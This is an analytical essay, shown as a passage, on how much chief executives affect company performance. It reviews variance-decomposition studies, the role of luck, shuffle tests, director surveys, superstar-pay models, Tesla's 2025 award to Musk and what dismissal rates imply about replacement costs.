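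Hambrick and Quigley think the standard method is too cautious. Researchers judge each chief executive against the firm's average, which includes that person's own results and those of later chief executives. Suppose a firm earns a 4 percent return on assets for five years, 8 percent for ten years under a new chief executive, and 4 percent again for five years under the next. The middle chief executive doubled the return, but the firm's average is 6 percent, so she gets credit for only 2 points. If the return had stayed at 8 percent after she left, the average would be 7 and she would get credit for only 1. Under the standard method, Louis Gerstner, whom many people credit with saving IBM, comes out as a poor chief executive.

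Hambrick and Quigley therefore replaced the firm's average with two measures of what each chief executive inherited: ROA in the two years before the appointment, and how highly investors valued the firm compared with others in its industry. In a sample of 830 chief executives, the CEO effect rose from 16.3 to 38.5 percent. *The "CEO in context" technique revisited* (Keller, Glaum and colleagues, 2023) applied the same method to a much larger US sample and generally confirmed that it produces a high estimate.

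The higher figure, 38.5 percent, is also biased and is better read as an upper limit. A chief executive who takes over after two unlucky years gets the credit when the firm's luck returns to normal. Any lasting strength of the firm that the two measures miss is also credited to the chief executive. With 830 chief executives and only 4,866 yearly results, about 8 of the 38.5 percentage points would be due to chance even if each year's luck were independent of the last.

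Other choices of sample and method also affect the estimates. Mackey (2008), in *The effect of CEOs on firm performance*, also argued that earlier studies had understated the influence of chief executives relative to industries and firms. Hambrick and Quigley list estimates of how much of the variation in US firms' profitability goes with the chief executive. These range from 8.7 to 31.6 percent, with most between 10 and 20.

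### How much of the share is chance

Terms for chief executives, like those for managers, fit luck as readily as skill. To measure this effect, Fitza (2014), in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects*, kept every firm, industry and chief executive in a large US dataset in place but replaced each year's ROA with a random number. Chief executives could not have influenced these numbers, yet over 100 trials they seemed to explain 13.3 percent of the variation, compared with 17.7 percent in the real data.

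Fitza subtracted 13.8 percent, the upper end of the margin of error for the chance figure, from 17.7 percent. That left 3.9 percent as the effect he could clearly distinguish from luck. Carrier Management (2015), a trade publication, reported that chance could account for over 70 percent of the CEO effect in past studies.

The size of the chance figure follows from simple arithmetic. In random data, each additional term explains, on average, as much of the variation as a single observation contributes:

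chance share = additional terms for chief executives ÷ yearly results

Quigley and Graffin repeated the exercise with 3,627 chief executives at 1,399 firms. Their statistical model has one term for each firm and another for each of its chief executives except one, which makes 2,228 additional terms. Dividing 2,228 by the 20,348 yearly results gives 10.9 percent, and the average in their trials was 11.0 percent. Fitza's figure was higher mainly because he included chief executives who had served only one year, and a term for such a person fits that year's result perfectly.

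Quigley and Graffin objected that Fitza had ignored adjusted R², which lowers the figure for each term in the equation. By this measure, chief executives explained 0 percent of the variation in the random data and 13.0 percent in the real data, down from 18.0.

The deduction is 5 points in the real data and 11 in the random data because the random data are all noise. In the real data, only about half of the variation is unexplained, so the chief executives' terms have about half as much noise to fit. Quigley and Graffin are right on this point, because Fitza's subtraction would be correct only if firms, industries and chief executives had no influence on profits.

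They also used a multilevel model, which groups years by chief executive, chief executives by firm, and firms by industry. It estimates how much chief executives' effects vary by measuring how much more similar a firm's performance is across one executive's years than it would be by chance. It does not fit a separate term for each executive. The CEO effect was 0.1 percent in the random data and 21.8 percent in the real data.

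The 21.8 percent is higher than the adjusted 13.0 percent mostly because the two methods treat a firm's average ROA differently. Firms in the sample had 2.6 chief executives on average, so a firm's average ROA partly reflects how good those few people happened to be. The method that enters firms first counts that part as a firm effect, while the multilevel model assigns it to the chief executives.

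### Luck that lasts

Both of Quigley and Graffin's corrections work if a firm's luck in one year is independent of its luck in other years. Fitza's first study used independent random numbers, so it could not test what happens when luck carries over from one year to the next. In a reply, *How much do CEOs really matter?*, Fitza (2017) argued that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the CEO effect is almost indistinguishable from luck, whichever method researchers use.

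Adjusted R² can fail to correct for luck that lasts several years. In *Leadership or luck?*, Berry and Fowler (2021) took data on US cities and shuffled the order in which each city's mayors had served. The shuffled mayors explained 61 percent of the variation in employment, or 53 percent by adjusted R². Much of this reflects lasting differences between cities, but after Berry and Fowler removed each city's average, the shuffled mayors still explained 21 percent by adjusted R². Employment rises and falls over several years, so the average over any block of consecutive years will differ from the city's overall average, whoever is mayor.

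A rough calculation shows that the multilevel model has the same weakness. Suppose chief executives make no difference, and half of a firm's good or bad luck carries over from one year to the next. The correlation between two years' results is then 0.5 for adjacent years, 0.25 for years two apart, and so on. If two successive chief executives serve five years each, the average correlation is about 0.31 between two years under the same person and 0.08 between two years under different people. The model would attribute this difference to the chief executives and estimate a CEO effect of about 23 percent, when the true effect is zero.

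The result depends on how long luck lasts. For large US firms, Berry and Fowler estimated that 17 percent of a year's deviation in ROA carried over to the next year, compared with 69 percent for operating ROA. By the same calculation, the illusory CEO effect would be about 7 percent for ROA and 30 percent for operating ROA. But some of that carry-over may be the chief executive's own steady influence, in which case a researcher who treats all of it as luck will subtract too much.

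Quigley and Graffin concede that they have not dealt with luck that coincides with a chief executive's tenure. A new chief executive may benefit from a product a predecessor developed, or inherit a disaster, as Mary Barra did with General Motors' recall over faulty ignitions. They suggest that such events should cancel out over many chief executives, since luck will hide a distinctive performance about as often as it creates one.

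Luck doesn't cancel out of the CEO effect, because the effect is a variance. Suppose chief executives' true effects have a standard deviation of 3 points of ROA, and lasting luck unrelated to them has a standard deviation of 2. The apparent effects then have a variance of 9 + 4 = 13, nearly half again as large as the true variance of 9. Luck does cancel out in the average effect, but that average is zero by construction and nobody is trying to measure it.

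So Fitza's 3.9 percent overcorrects for ordinary noise, while the 21.8 percent includes an unknown amount of lasting luck. *Revisiting the CEO Effect Through a Machine Learning Lens* criticises nearly all earlier studies for relying on the same data they used to fit their equations. An equation that had merely fitted noise would predict new data badly. But testing on new data would not separate lasting luck from lasting skill, since both help to predict next year's profit.

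### Shuffling the order of leaders

Berry and Fowler's test relies on timing, the one thing that should distinguish a leader's influence from lasting luck. Performance should change more often when the leader changes than at other times if leaders matter, but not if only luck does.

One test of whether leaders matter first measures how much of the variation in performance the real leaders explain. It then shuffles the order in which each organisation's leaders served, keeping the length of every tenure and the real history of results, and measures again. The shuffled leaders can fit noise and long runs of luck as well as the real ones can, so if leaders have no effect, the real order should explain no more of the variation than a typical shuffle.

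Suppose a firm's ROA is 10 percent for four years under one chief executive and 4 percent for two years under the next. The real order of chief executives explains all of the variation. If a shuffle assigns the second chief executive to the first two years and the first chief executive to the last four, the equation predicts 10 percent for the first two years and 7 percent for the rest, which explains 25 percent of the variation. A better fit at one firm could be luck, but luck is an unlikely explanation if the real order fits better across hundreds of firms. This shuffle keeps chief executives at their own firm, whereas the placebo test of manager style moved managers to companies where they had never worked.

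Berry and Fowler applied the test to nearly 600 large US firms from 1970 onwards, and to politicians and sports coaches:

| Leaders | Outcome | Explained by the real order | Explained by the average shuffle | Shuffles that fitted better than the real order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | ROA | 13.6% | 14.7% | 41% |
| Chief executives | Operating ROA | 14.7% | 16.8% | 71% |
| Chief executives | Cash holdings | 16.9% | 14.8% | 3% |
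| Heads of government | Economic growth | 27.5% | 24.4% | 0.3% |
| American football coaches (NFL) | Games won | 35.0% | 31.8% | 1.5% |
| Basketball coaches (NBA) | Games won | 41.5% | 31.5% | less than 0.1% |

The gap between the real order and the average shuffle understates the leaders' share, because a shuffled tenure often overlaps with the real one and captures some of that leader's effect. So Berry and Fowler used simulations to convert the gaps into shares. Heads of government accounted for about 24 percent of the variation in growth within countries, football coaches for about 21 percent of the variation in games won, and basketball coaches for about 30 percent. The evidence for heads of government came from autocracies and countries that had changed their form of government, with no sign of an effect in established democracies.

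For chief executives, the real order explained slightly less of the variation in return on assets than the average shuffled order did. Only one of the nine outcomes, cash holdings, showed a statistically significant effect. If chief executives had no influence at all, nine independent tests would still produce at least one such result 37 percent of the time.

Berry and Fowler's simulations suggest that the test reliably detects effects of 15 percent or more in most settings, but not effects of 5 percent. The test had more statistical power for chief executives than for heads of government. Taken at face value, the result is therefore strong evidence against a CEO effect of 20 percent but weak evidence against one of 5 percent.

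But the test is probably less sensitive than the simulations imply. For overheads, the real order explained 57 percent of the variation and the average shuffle 25 percent. That gap corresponds to a CEO effect of about 30 percent, the highest Berry and Fowler simulated. In their simulations, an effect of 25 percent was virtually certain to be significant. Yet 6 percent of the overheads shuffles fitted better than the real order, so the result narrowly missed significance. Real company accounts evidently contain extreme years or long runs that the simulated data lacked.

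The test also requires leaders to affect results only while they serve, and to the same extent throughout. A football coach can affect results from the first game of the season by picking the team. Bandiera and colleagues found that a chief executive may need three years to make a difference, and the effects of a good acquisition or a neglected factory may last well into the next person's tenure. These delays make the change that the test relies on harder to detect. They could explain part of the contrast between coaches and chief executives, though Berry and Fowler did detect the influence of heads of government, who also work slowly.

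Boards also dismiss chief executives after bad results, which Berry and Fowler show can bias the test in either direction. In their data, return on assets in one year barely predicted whether the chief executive would leave in the next, and simulations with a link that weak produced few false positives. But Jenter and Lewellen attributed 38 to 55 percent of departures to bad performance. The link is probably stronger than a single year's return on assets shows, so the bias may be larger than Berry and Fowler suppose.

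Jenter and colleagues found unusually large changes in profitability after chief executives died suddenly, when no board had chosen the timing, so a CEO effect of exactly zero is hard to believe. Chief executives probably account for some of the variation in profits, though probably less than the 20 percent or so that multilevel models estimate. No study has narrowed the range further.

### What a share is worth in profit

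A share of variance sounds smaller than it is, because variance is measured in squared points. The standard deviation, which is in ordinary points of ROA, is its square root:

standard deviation of chief executives' effects = √(CEO effect × total variance of ROA)

In Quigley and Graffin's multilevel model, 13.7 of the total variance of 62.8 in return on assets (ROA), or about 22 percent, goes with the chief executive. That makes the standard deviation of the chief executive effect 3.7 percentage points. If the effects follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of chief executives raise or lower ROA by less than 3.7 points, and about a sixth raise it by more. At a firm with $1 billion in assets, 3.7 points is $37 million a year. The average ROA in the sample was 4.6 percent, so an average firm would earn 8.3 percent under a chief executive one standard deviation above the average.

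A much smaller share of the variance would still matter, because the standard deviation is the square root of the variance and so falls proportionally less. If the CEO effect were 3.9 percent of the same total variance, as Fitza estimates, its standard deviation would be 1.6 points, or $16 million a year at the same firm. That is more than two-fifths of the profit difference implied by Quigley and Graffin's estimate, even though Fitza's share is less than a fifth of theirs. Neither estimate supports the view that it makes no difference who runs a company.

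The conversion also changes comparisons between kinds of firm. Quigley, Chirico and Baù (2022), in *Does the CEO effect on performance differ in private versus public firms?*, studied Swedish firms with more than 250 employees. The CEO effect on ROA was 23.8 percent in private firms and 16.6 percent in listed ones. In points, the standard deviations were 6.7 and 5.0. Private owners may give their chief executives more discretion. A larger effect means that results differ more between chief executives, in both directions. The researchers point out that it does not mean the chief executives are better.

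### Whether chief executives matter more than they used to

The measured CEO effect has grown over time. Quigley and Hambrick (2015), in *Has the “CEO Effect” Increased in Recent Decades?*, assembled data on 1,015 US firms and 2,732 chief executives from 1950 to 2009. For the early decades, they searched newspapers and company filings to find out who was really in charge. Lieberson and O'Connor had counted any new president or chairman as a change of leader, so they must have included some changes that left the same person in control.

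| Return on assets | 1950–1969 | 1970–1989 | 1990–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEO effect, entering chief executives last | 7.8% | 10.8% | 15.7% |
| CEO effect, multilevel model | 13.8% | 17.8% | 22.9% |
| Firm, entering factors in turn | 47.9% | 34.7% | 31.8% |
| Industry, entering factors in turn | 16.1% | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Unexplained, entering factors in turn | 22.9% | 46.4% | 46.7% |
| Standard deviation of ROA, in points | 3.7 | 6.1 | 11.6 |

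Return on sales and the ratio of market value to book value showed the same trend. The chief executive effect grew far more in points of ROA than as a share of the variation, because results in general became more spread out. In the multilevel estimates, the standard deviation of chief executives' effects rose from about 1.4 points in the first period to 5.5 in the last.

Quigley and Hambrick suggest several reasons for the trend. From the late 1970s, shareholders pressed chief executives to take bigger risks. Competition sped up, and managers gained more strategies to choose from, such as moving production abroad. Investors' growing faith in leaders could explain why share prices react more to chief executives' sudden deaths, but it can't explain the trend in profits, which is measured from company accounts.

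But it can come from luck. The unexplained part of ROA doubled between the first period and the last, so the terms for individual chief executives could fit more noise. That would raise the estimates in the first row of the table even if chief executives mattered no more than before. Ordinary noise should not affect the multilevel estimates, but runs of luck lasting several years can, and these may well have grown too as markets became more volatile. Quigley and Hambrick themselves note that wider gaps between winners and losers encourage people to credit or blame the chief executive.

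### Why the share says nothing about losing one person

The CEO effect describes how much results differ among all the people who have held the job, but the loss when one of them leaves depends on that person and their successor.

Taken at face value, Quigley and Graffin's 3.7 points implies that if every firm replaced its chief executive with someone drawn at random from all chief executives, the difference between the old one and the new one would have a standard deviation of √(13.7 + 13.7) ≈ 5.2 points of ROA. The average difference would be zero, and half of the firms would gain, leaving aside any losses from the change itself. A large CEO effect is therefore as much a reason to replace a weak chief executive as to keep a strong one.

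Chief executives may be hard to replace even if the CEO effect is small. As Berry and Fowler point out, careful hiring may ensure that only capable people get the job. If they all do it equally well, the effect is zero, but a chief executive picked at random could still ruin the company. The effect also leaves out almost all the harm that a change of leadership does to performance. Every new chief executive brings one such change, so the harm lowers all their results and creates little difference between them.

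What the share can tell a board is how much of its own chief executive's record to believe. Suppose ROA has been 6 points above what the year, the industry and the firm would predict, on average over five years. Part of that is probably luck. If each year's luck is independent, the best estimate of the chief executive's true effect is

estimate = record × CEO variance ÷ (CEO variance + yearly variance ÷ number of years)

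With Quigley and Graffin's figures, the CEO variance is 13.7 and the unexplained yearly variance is 32.0, so the estimate is 6 × 13.7 ÷ (13.7 + 32.0 ÷ 5) ≈ 4.1 points. If the CEO effect is only 3.9 percent of the total variance and the rest of the 13.7 is yearly luck, the estimate falls to about 1.3 points. Luck that persists from year to year would lower both estimates.

Those estimates equal the expected loss only if the successor is likely to be an average chief executive. If the firm has a deputy whose effect would be 3 points, it would expect to lose 1.1 points in the first case and gain 1.7 in the second, before transition costs and pay.

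Even with an outcome as clear-cut as games won, it takes years to tell who is good. Berry and Fowler simulated football leagues in which coaches made no difference, to see how often luck alone would produce the best records in NFL history. They could not rule out luck for any coach from his first four seasons alone. But only five of 10,000 simulated leagues produced a record as good as Bill Belichick's over 17 seasons with the New England Patriots. Quigley and Hambrick observed each chief executive for between five and six years on average, and a company's profits are a noisier measure of its leader than a football team's results are of its coach. A board has therefore usually seen too few years of results to know that its chief executive is far better than any possible successor.

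## How scarce directors and the public think executive talent is

Directors hold firm opinions about how good their chief executives are, despite having so little evidence. In the summer of 2017, Stanford Graduate School of Business and the university's Rock Center for Corporate Governance surveyed 113 directors of Fortune 250 companies, the 250 largest in the United States by revenue, to find out how many people they thought could run these companies.

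### Fewer than four people

| What the directors estimated | Average answer |
|---|---|
| People, inside or outside the company, who could take over today and do at least as well as its chief executive | Fewer than 4 |
| People who could do the same at the company's biggest competitor | 6 |
| People with the skills to lead a turnaround at a large company in the industry | 9 |

Ninety-eight percent of the directors called the job extremely or very challenging. The 18 recruiters and pay consultants who advise these companies and were also surveyed were only modestly more optimistic about the supply of candidates.

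Donatiello, Larcker and Tayan (2018), in *CEO talent*, took the answers as a sign that outstanding chief executives are scarcer than governance experts may realise. In *Are CEOs a Dime a Dozen or Worth Their Weight in Gold?*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they argue that directors should know how scarce they are, because directors discuss succession regularly and ought to have identified specific candidates. But directors almost never find out how the people they passed over would have done, and they have a reason to think well of the person they appointed.

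The answer about competitors may reflect such a bias. If directors judged every company by the same standard, and their competitors were much like their own companies, the first two answers should be about equal. Instead, the directors thought that their own chief executive was harder to match than their rival's. Some of the difference is probably due to loyalty, but some may arise because the biggest competitor is a smaller company that is easier to run, or because directors know more about the particular demands of their own company.

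Even if the directors were right, the number of people who could do at least as well does not measure how much a company would lose by replacing its chief executive. Suppose three people could match the chief executive and another 50 would each make the company worth 0.1 percent less. A director who knew this would answer "three", although the company could choose any of the 53 and lose almost nothing. If the 50 would instead ruin the company, the answer would still be three. If the company can hire one of the three, it loses only the transition cost, plus or minus any difference in pay.

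An answer of "fewer than four" is worrying only if none of those people would take the job, or if the next best candidate is much worse. The question was about who could take over "today", so the pool is smaller than it would be after a year's preparation.

### Forty percent of the credit

In an earlier survey, conducted with the recruitment firm Heidrick & Struggles in 2016, Stanford Graduate School of Business asked 107 chief executives and directors of Fortune 500 companies how much of a company's performance was directly attributable to the chief executive's efforts. Directors said 40 percent, and chief executives said 30 percent. Directors attributed 73 percent to the whole senior management team, including the chief executive, while chief executives attributed 50 percent to the team.

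Surprisingly, chief executives claimed less credit than their boards gave them. They may have been modest, but they also see more of their colleagues' work and of the factors no one at the company controls.

In *CEO Pay, Performance, and Value Sharing*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the Stanford researchers compared the directors' 40 percent with statistical estimates of the CEO effect, citing a low of 3.9 percent from Thomas and a high of 29.2 percent from Mackey. They concluded that directors put the effect above even the highest estimate.

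Directors' estimates are hard to compare with the CEO effect, which measures a share of the variance in performance. A director who credits the chief executive with 40 percent of "performance" may instead be thinking of a share of the work, the profit or the important decisions.

If the directors did mean a share of variance, their answer was closer to the research than the percentages suggest. If chief executives accounted for 40 percent of the total variance in Quigley and Graffin's data, the standard deviation of their effects would be √(0.40 × 62.8) ≈ 5.0 points of ROA. Quigley and Graffin's own multilevel estimate was 3.7 points, which is probably too high.

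Most evidence of what the public thinks about chief executives comes from polls about pay. In a 2016 poll by the Rock Center, 70 percent of Americans thought chief executives' pay was a problem, compared with 25 percent of the chief executives and directors in the Stanford survey. These answers are a poor guide to how scarce the public thinks executive talent is, because someone can consider a chief executive both irreplaceable and overpaid.

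The gap was smaller when the question was how much a chief executive should receive if the company's value rose by $100 million. The median American chose $500,000, and the median chief executive or director chose $1.5 million. The averages were close, at $3.2 million and $3.6 million, because some people in both groups chose very large amounts.

### When British boards had to pay less

Compared with directors, investors think good chief executives are easier to find. In *CEO compensation*, Edmans, Gosling and Jenter (2023) surveyed directors and investors about how they set pay. The sample was more than 200 directors of companies in the FTSE All-Share, an index of companies listed in London, and more than 150 investors in British shares.

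Edmans reports in Board Agenda, a magazine for directors, that 65 percent of directors said the most important goal in setting pay was to attract the right chief executive, compared with 44 percent of investors. Most investors (51 percent) put motivating the chief executive first. Only 32 percent of investors expected any harm if companies cut chief executives' pay by a third. Directors strongly disagreed, although they were more open to a cut across the whole market, which would give their own chief executive less reason to leave.

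Investors own shares in many companies and see many changes of leader, but they leave the search for a successor to directors, who may be blamed if it goes badly. Either group could therefore be wrong about how scarce executive talent is.

Edmans and his colleagues found a way to check. Of the directors, 77 percent had at some point offered less pay than they thought best because investors pressed them to. The survey asked these directors what happened next:

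| Consequence of offering less | Share of these directors |
|---|---|
| The chief executive left | 7% |
| The company hired a less expensive chief executive | 13% |
| The chief executive was less motivated | 42% |
| No adverse effects | 41% |

Edmans concludes that the 41 percent had underestimated how far they could lower pay. The directors' reports are better evidence than a general opinion, because they describe something that had happened, and the directors had no obvious reason to admit that their earlier fears were wrong. But the cuts may have been small, and boards may have resisted investors hardest where they thought the chief executive would leave. The lower motivation is also only the directors' impression.

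The answers are about whether a chief executive will leave, though, not what the company would lose. A board may keep an executive cheaply because no other company wants that person. It may also lose one to a higher bidder and find an equally good successor within a month.

### The romance of leadership

In 1985, Meindl, Ehrlich and Dukerich argued that people overestimate leaders' influence on how organisations perform, a tendency they called the romance of leadership. They wanted to explain why people remained committed to the idea of leadership when studies such as Lieberson and O'Connor's seemed to find that leaders mattered little. They proposed, according to *'No More Heroes'* (Collinson, Jones and Grint, 2018), that crediting a leader gives people a simple and reassuring account of complicated, hard-to-predict events.

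Meindl and his colleagues studied what the business press and academic journals wrote about leaders, then ran three experiments in which participants learned how an organisation had performed and judged the causes. As Bligh and Schyns recount in *The Romance Lives On*, people who saw very good or very bad results were more likely to attribute them to the leader than to subordinates or outside events, even though all three were equally likely causes. The press also paid more attention to leaders when companies were doing unusually well or badly.

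It may seem sensible to credit a leader more for an extraordinary result than for an ordinary one. Suppose leaders account for 20 percent of the variance in results and other causes for the rest, and both follow bell curves. The best guess is then that the leader contributed a fifth of any departure from the average:

- if ROA is 5 points above average, the leader probably added about 1 point
- if ROA is 20 points above average, the leader probably added about 4 points

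The leader deserves more points in the second case but the same fraction of the credit. So people who assign the leader a larger fraction when results are extreme are mistaken, unless exceptional leaders are more common than exceptional luck.

This mistake can make a leader look either indispensable or intolerable. After a record year, the board will overestimate how much it would lose if the chief executive left, and after a disaster it will overestimate how much it would gain by replacing them. Gibson and Schroeder (2003), in a study that Bligh and Schyns review, found that people at the top of an organisation get more blame for failures than credit for successes, while the reverse is true lower down.

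Weber, Camerer and colleagues (2001) produced the error in a controlled experiment, described in *The Illusion of Leadership*. Participants played a game in which everyone earned the most if the whole group chose the same efficient action. Earlier research had shown that small groups nearly always manage this and large groups rarely do. After two or three rounds, the experimenters randomly picked one player as the "leader" to give a speech urging the others to choose the efficient action.

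The small groups succeeded and the large ones failed, as the researchers had predicted from group size alone. But the players attributed the difference to the leaders, and rated those of the small groups as more effective. The leaders were chosen at random and gave similar speeches, so they can't have differed systematically in skill. The players made this mistake even though they had taken part in the game themselves. However, they saw only their own group, so they couldn't compare how small and large groups were doing.

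A related finding has held up less well. In 1987, Meindl and Ehrlich gave 111 MBA students a fact sheet about a company and varied only the explanation for its success. Students who read that leadership was the reason rated the company as more profitable and less risky than students who read about its employees, its market or changes in regulation. Hammond, Schyns and colleagues, in *The Romance of Leadership*, tried to reproduce this in four studies, two of which followed the original closely, using a fictitious drug company. They did not find that people viewed a company more favourably when its leader got the credit.

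The failed replications cast doubt on whether admiration for leaders makes people overvalue companies. They didn't test whether people give leaders too much credit, so they don't count against the 1985 finding or the result from the coordination game.

It is uncertain how far this applies to directors. Bligh and Schyns suggest that people romanticise distant leaders most, because those who work closely with a leader also see the constraints the leader faces, but they knew of no study that had tested this. Directors meet the chief executive regularly and receive detailed accounts. But they also get much of their information about the company from the chief executive, who has an interest in how they explain its results.

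### Boards in search of a saviour

Rakesh Khurana, a sociologist at Harvard Business School, argued in *Searching for a Corporate Savior* (2002) that boards help create the scarcity they complain about. According to strategy+business' *Reconsidering the Charismatic CEO*, he studied how 850 US companies chose their chief executives. He found that the companies were drawn to people whose fame and personality impressed analysts and journalists, but whose experience did not necessarily suit the business.

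When a struggling company looks for someone like this, Khurana argues, investors and the press pressure the board to choose someone they will recognise. The board therefore considers only a few people, most of whom have already run a prominent company. Those few can then demand a great deal of money and power, which seems to confirm how rare they are.

His example is the telephone company AT&T, which passed over an internal candidate in the 1990s and hired Michael Armstrong, the head of the defence and satellite company Hughes Electronics. Harvard Magazine's *The Cult of the Charismatic CEO* reports that AT&T's market value rose by $4 billion on the day he was selected. Armstrong had done nothing at AT&T yet, so the rise reflected only what investors expected of him. But a board that sees such a reaction will feel it chose well.

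The size of the pool depends heavily on how a board defines a qualified candidate. If a Fortune 250 board considers only people who now run another Fortune 250 company, it has 249 candidates, of whom perhaps ten know its industry. If it also considers the ten most senior managers below the chief executive at each of the 250 companies, including its own, it has about 2,750. Most of them would be unsuitable, but the board can't tell which ones without considering them. Donatiello made a similar point about the 2017 survey, saying that directors' fear of a bad choice narrows their view of who might be acceptable.

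Khurana's account of boards looking for a saviour fits the search for a famous outsider much better than the usual succession, since large US companies mostly promote from within and seldom hire another company's chief executive. But the same pattern supports his broader point, because it shows that many boards found an acceptable chief executive among people who weren't famous outside the company.

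### How a tiny difference in talent can justify high pay

Directors often defend high pay by saying that executive talent is scarce, but high pay doesn't prove that an executive is hard to replace. Economists have shown that in a competitive market, very large companies will pay a great deal for an executive who is only very slightly better than the next one.

Suppose there are three executives and three companies, worth $100 billion, $50 billion and $20 billion. Alice would make any company worth 0.01 percent more than Bob would, and Bob would make it worth 0.01 percent more than Carol would. Carol earns $1 million.

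1. The smallest company would gain 0.01 percent of $20 billion, or $2 million, by having Bob instead of Carol. To keep Bob, the middle company must therefore pay him at least $3 million.
2. The middle company would gain 0.01 percent of $50 billion, or $5 million, by having Alice instead of Bob. To keep Alice, the largest company must pay her at least $8 million.

Alice earns eight times as much as Carol, although a company would be worth only 0.02 percent more under her than under Carol. If Alice left and the largest company hired Bob, its value would fall by $10 million, or 0.01 percent, not counting any saving on pay.

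With many companies ranked by size and many executives ranked by talent, the same bidding happens at every step:

pay at one rank − pay at the next rank down = value of the next company down × difference in talent

Pay at the top is the sum of all these steps, so small differences in talent can add up to a large difference in pay. Gabaix and Landier used this reasoning in 2008 to work out how much talent must differ to explain the pay that large US companies offered. They found that replacing the 250th most talented chief executive with the most talented one would raise the company's value by only 0.016 percent. For a company worth $25 billion, that is $4 million. Yet in the same calculation, the top chief executive earned over 500 percent more than the 250th.

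Their pay formula shows where the large gap comes from:

pay = constant × (value of a typical large company)^(2/3) × (value of the executive's own company)^(1/3)

In their calibration, a company's value is inversely proportional to its rank, so the largest company is worth 250 times as much as the 250th. The cube root of 250 is about 6.3, so the largest company's chief executive earns about 6.3 times as much as the 250th's. If every company becomes six times as valuable, both terms grow and pay also rises sixfold. That matches what happened in the United States between 1980 and 2003, and it requires no change in chief executives' talent.

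Marko Terviö's *The Difference That CEOs Make*, also from 2008, used a similar model and reached a similar conclusion. Most of the variation in pay came from differences between companies, and the variation in ability implied by the pay affected shareholders relatively little.

These results largely explain how chief executives can be highly paid yet easy to replace. They also suggest that directors could be right that fewer than four people would do at least as well as their chief executive, but wrong to fear losing that executive, because the fifth person might be only a few thousandths of a percent worse.

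But 0.016 percent is a poor estimate of what a company would lose. When chief executives died suddenly, share prices rose or fell by about 3.6 percentage points more than usual, more than 200 times as much. Even if 0.016 percent were the gain from one year's work, five years' work would add only 0.08 percent.

The main reason for the discrepancy is that the model deals with talent that is visible and equally useful at any company of a given size. Other companies will not bid for a founder's knowledge of her own customers, or for ability that nobody can recognise, so neither shows up in the market price of talent. The model also leaves out the cost of changing chief executives, and it compares the most talented ones only with each other, whereas a company may have to choose a much less talented replacement.

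The calculation also infers talent from pay by assuming that competition for talent sets pay, so it can't test that assumption. If boards overestimate how much executives differ, they will bid against each other accordingly, and pay will reflect how indispensable boards think executives are. If entrenched executives set their own pay, it may not reflect even that.

Later tests of the theory have had mixed results. In *CEO Pay and Firm Size*, Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat checked it against data from 2004 to 2011. During the 2007–2009 financial crisis, company values fell by 17 percent and pay by 28 percent. Over the next two years, values rose by 19 percent and pay by 22 percent. Pay moved in the direction the theory predicts, but during the crisis it fell considerably more than one for one with company value. Boards could produce much the same pattern by copying what similar companies paid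 or by setting pay as a fraction of the company's value.

*Does the Market for CEO Talent Explain Controversial CEO Pay Practices?* tests more directly whether large companies pay more because they compete for talent. If they do, the link between size and pay should be weaker in industries where a chief executive's skills are of little use elsewhere. The study found very little evidence of a weaker link in those industries, and concluded that company size may be a proxy for something other than talent.

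### Tesla's case for keeping Musk

Tesla's 2025 pay plan offers far more than this theory can justify. With the company worth $1.4 trillion, a gain of 0.016 percent would be $224 million, or about $2.2 billion if it recurred every year for ten years. Musk receives the full award of nearly $1 trillion in stock only if Tesla meets a series of market-value and operational targets, so the expected cost is lower. But a board that offers such terms must believe Musk is worth far more to Tesla than a merely excellent chief executive would be.

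A special committee of the board worked on the award for seven months. In the letter of 27 October, Tesla presented the vote as a choice about whether to keep him, asking shareholders if they wanted to "retain Elon as Tesla's CEO" and motivate him to make Tesla the world's most valuable company. In a presentation for shareholders, Tesla (2025) pointed to the "one-of-a-kind" value the company had delivered, predicted another wave of growth and concluded that "we must retain and incentivize Elon Musk".

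That success doesn't show how Tesla would do under somebody else. It is also extreme, and people are most inclined to give leaders too much credit when results are extreme. The board may still be right, because Musk has led Tesla for much longer than most chief executives last, and studies of startups suggest that people who helped build a company can be very hard to replace. But to justify the award, directors would need to estimate what Tesla would be worth under the best successor it could get, and Denholm, the board's chair, gave no such estimate.

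The targets have the same weakness. If Tesla's value rises sixfold, shareholders will gain much more than they pay Musk, but the award will be a good bargain only if a cheaper successor would have achieved much less.

Meridian Compensation Partners (2025), a pay consultancy, notes that Musk must have developed a succession plan to earn the last two of the award's 12 instalments. He can earn the first ten without one. The shares he earns vest only after seven and a half or ten years, and only if he still works at Tesla. The award therefore gives him a strong reason to stay for most of a decade but a much weaker one to prepare a successor.

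## Whether boards overestimate the cost of replacing a chief executive

Directors risk nothing by saying in a survey that their chief executive is hard to match, but keeping a bad one can cost shareholders hundreds of millions of dollars. Boards' decisions may therefore be better evidence of what they believe than their survey answers. Boards of large US companies dismiss only about 2 percent of their chief executives a year, and economists have tried to infer from this low rate how expensive boards think a change is.

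### How a dismissal rate implies a cost

Taylor (2010), in *Why are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, modelled a board that can't observe its chief executive's ability directly:

1. The board appoints someone of unknown ability.
2. Each year it sees the company's profits and other evidence, such as changes in market share, and revises its estimate of that person's ability.
3. It dismisses the chief executive when the expected gain from starting again with somebody new exceeds the cost of the change.

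That gain is larger than the gap between the incumbent and an average successor, because the board can keep a good successor for years and replace a bad one.

Researchers can't observe the cost in step 3, but they can infer it. The higher it is, the worse a chief executive has to look before the board acts, so boards dismiss fewer of them. Taylor therefore looked for the cost at which boards in the model would dismiss as many chief executives as real boards do.

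A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose each board reviews its chief executive once and estimates how much more or less the company would be worth under an average successor. The estimates follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 3 percent of the company's assets. Boards dismiss everyone for whom the estimated gain exceeds the cost:

| Share of chief executives dismissed | Cost that boards must be acting on |
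|---|---|
| 13% | 3.4% of assets |
| 5% | 4.9% of assets |
| 2% | 6.2% of assets |

The inferred cost depends just as much on how widely chief executives differ in ability. If the standard deviation were 1.5 percent, a dismissal rate of 2 percent would imply a cost of only 3.1 percent. Taylor put the standard deviation at 2.4 points of ROA a year, within the range of 1.6 to 3.7 points that studies of the CEO effect imply. But luck that persists can make chief executives look more different than they are, which would make the inferred cost too high.

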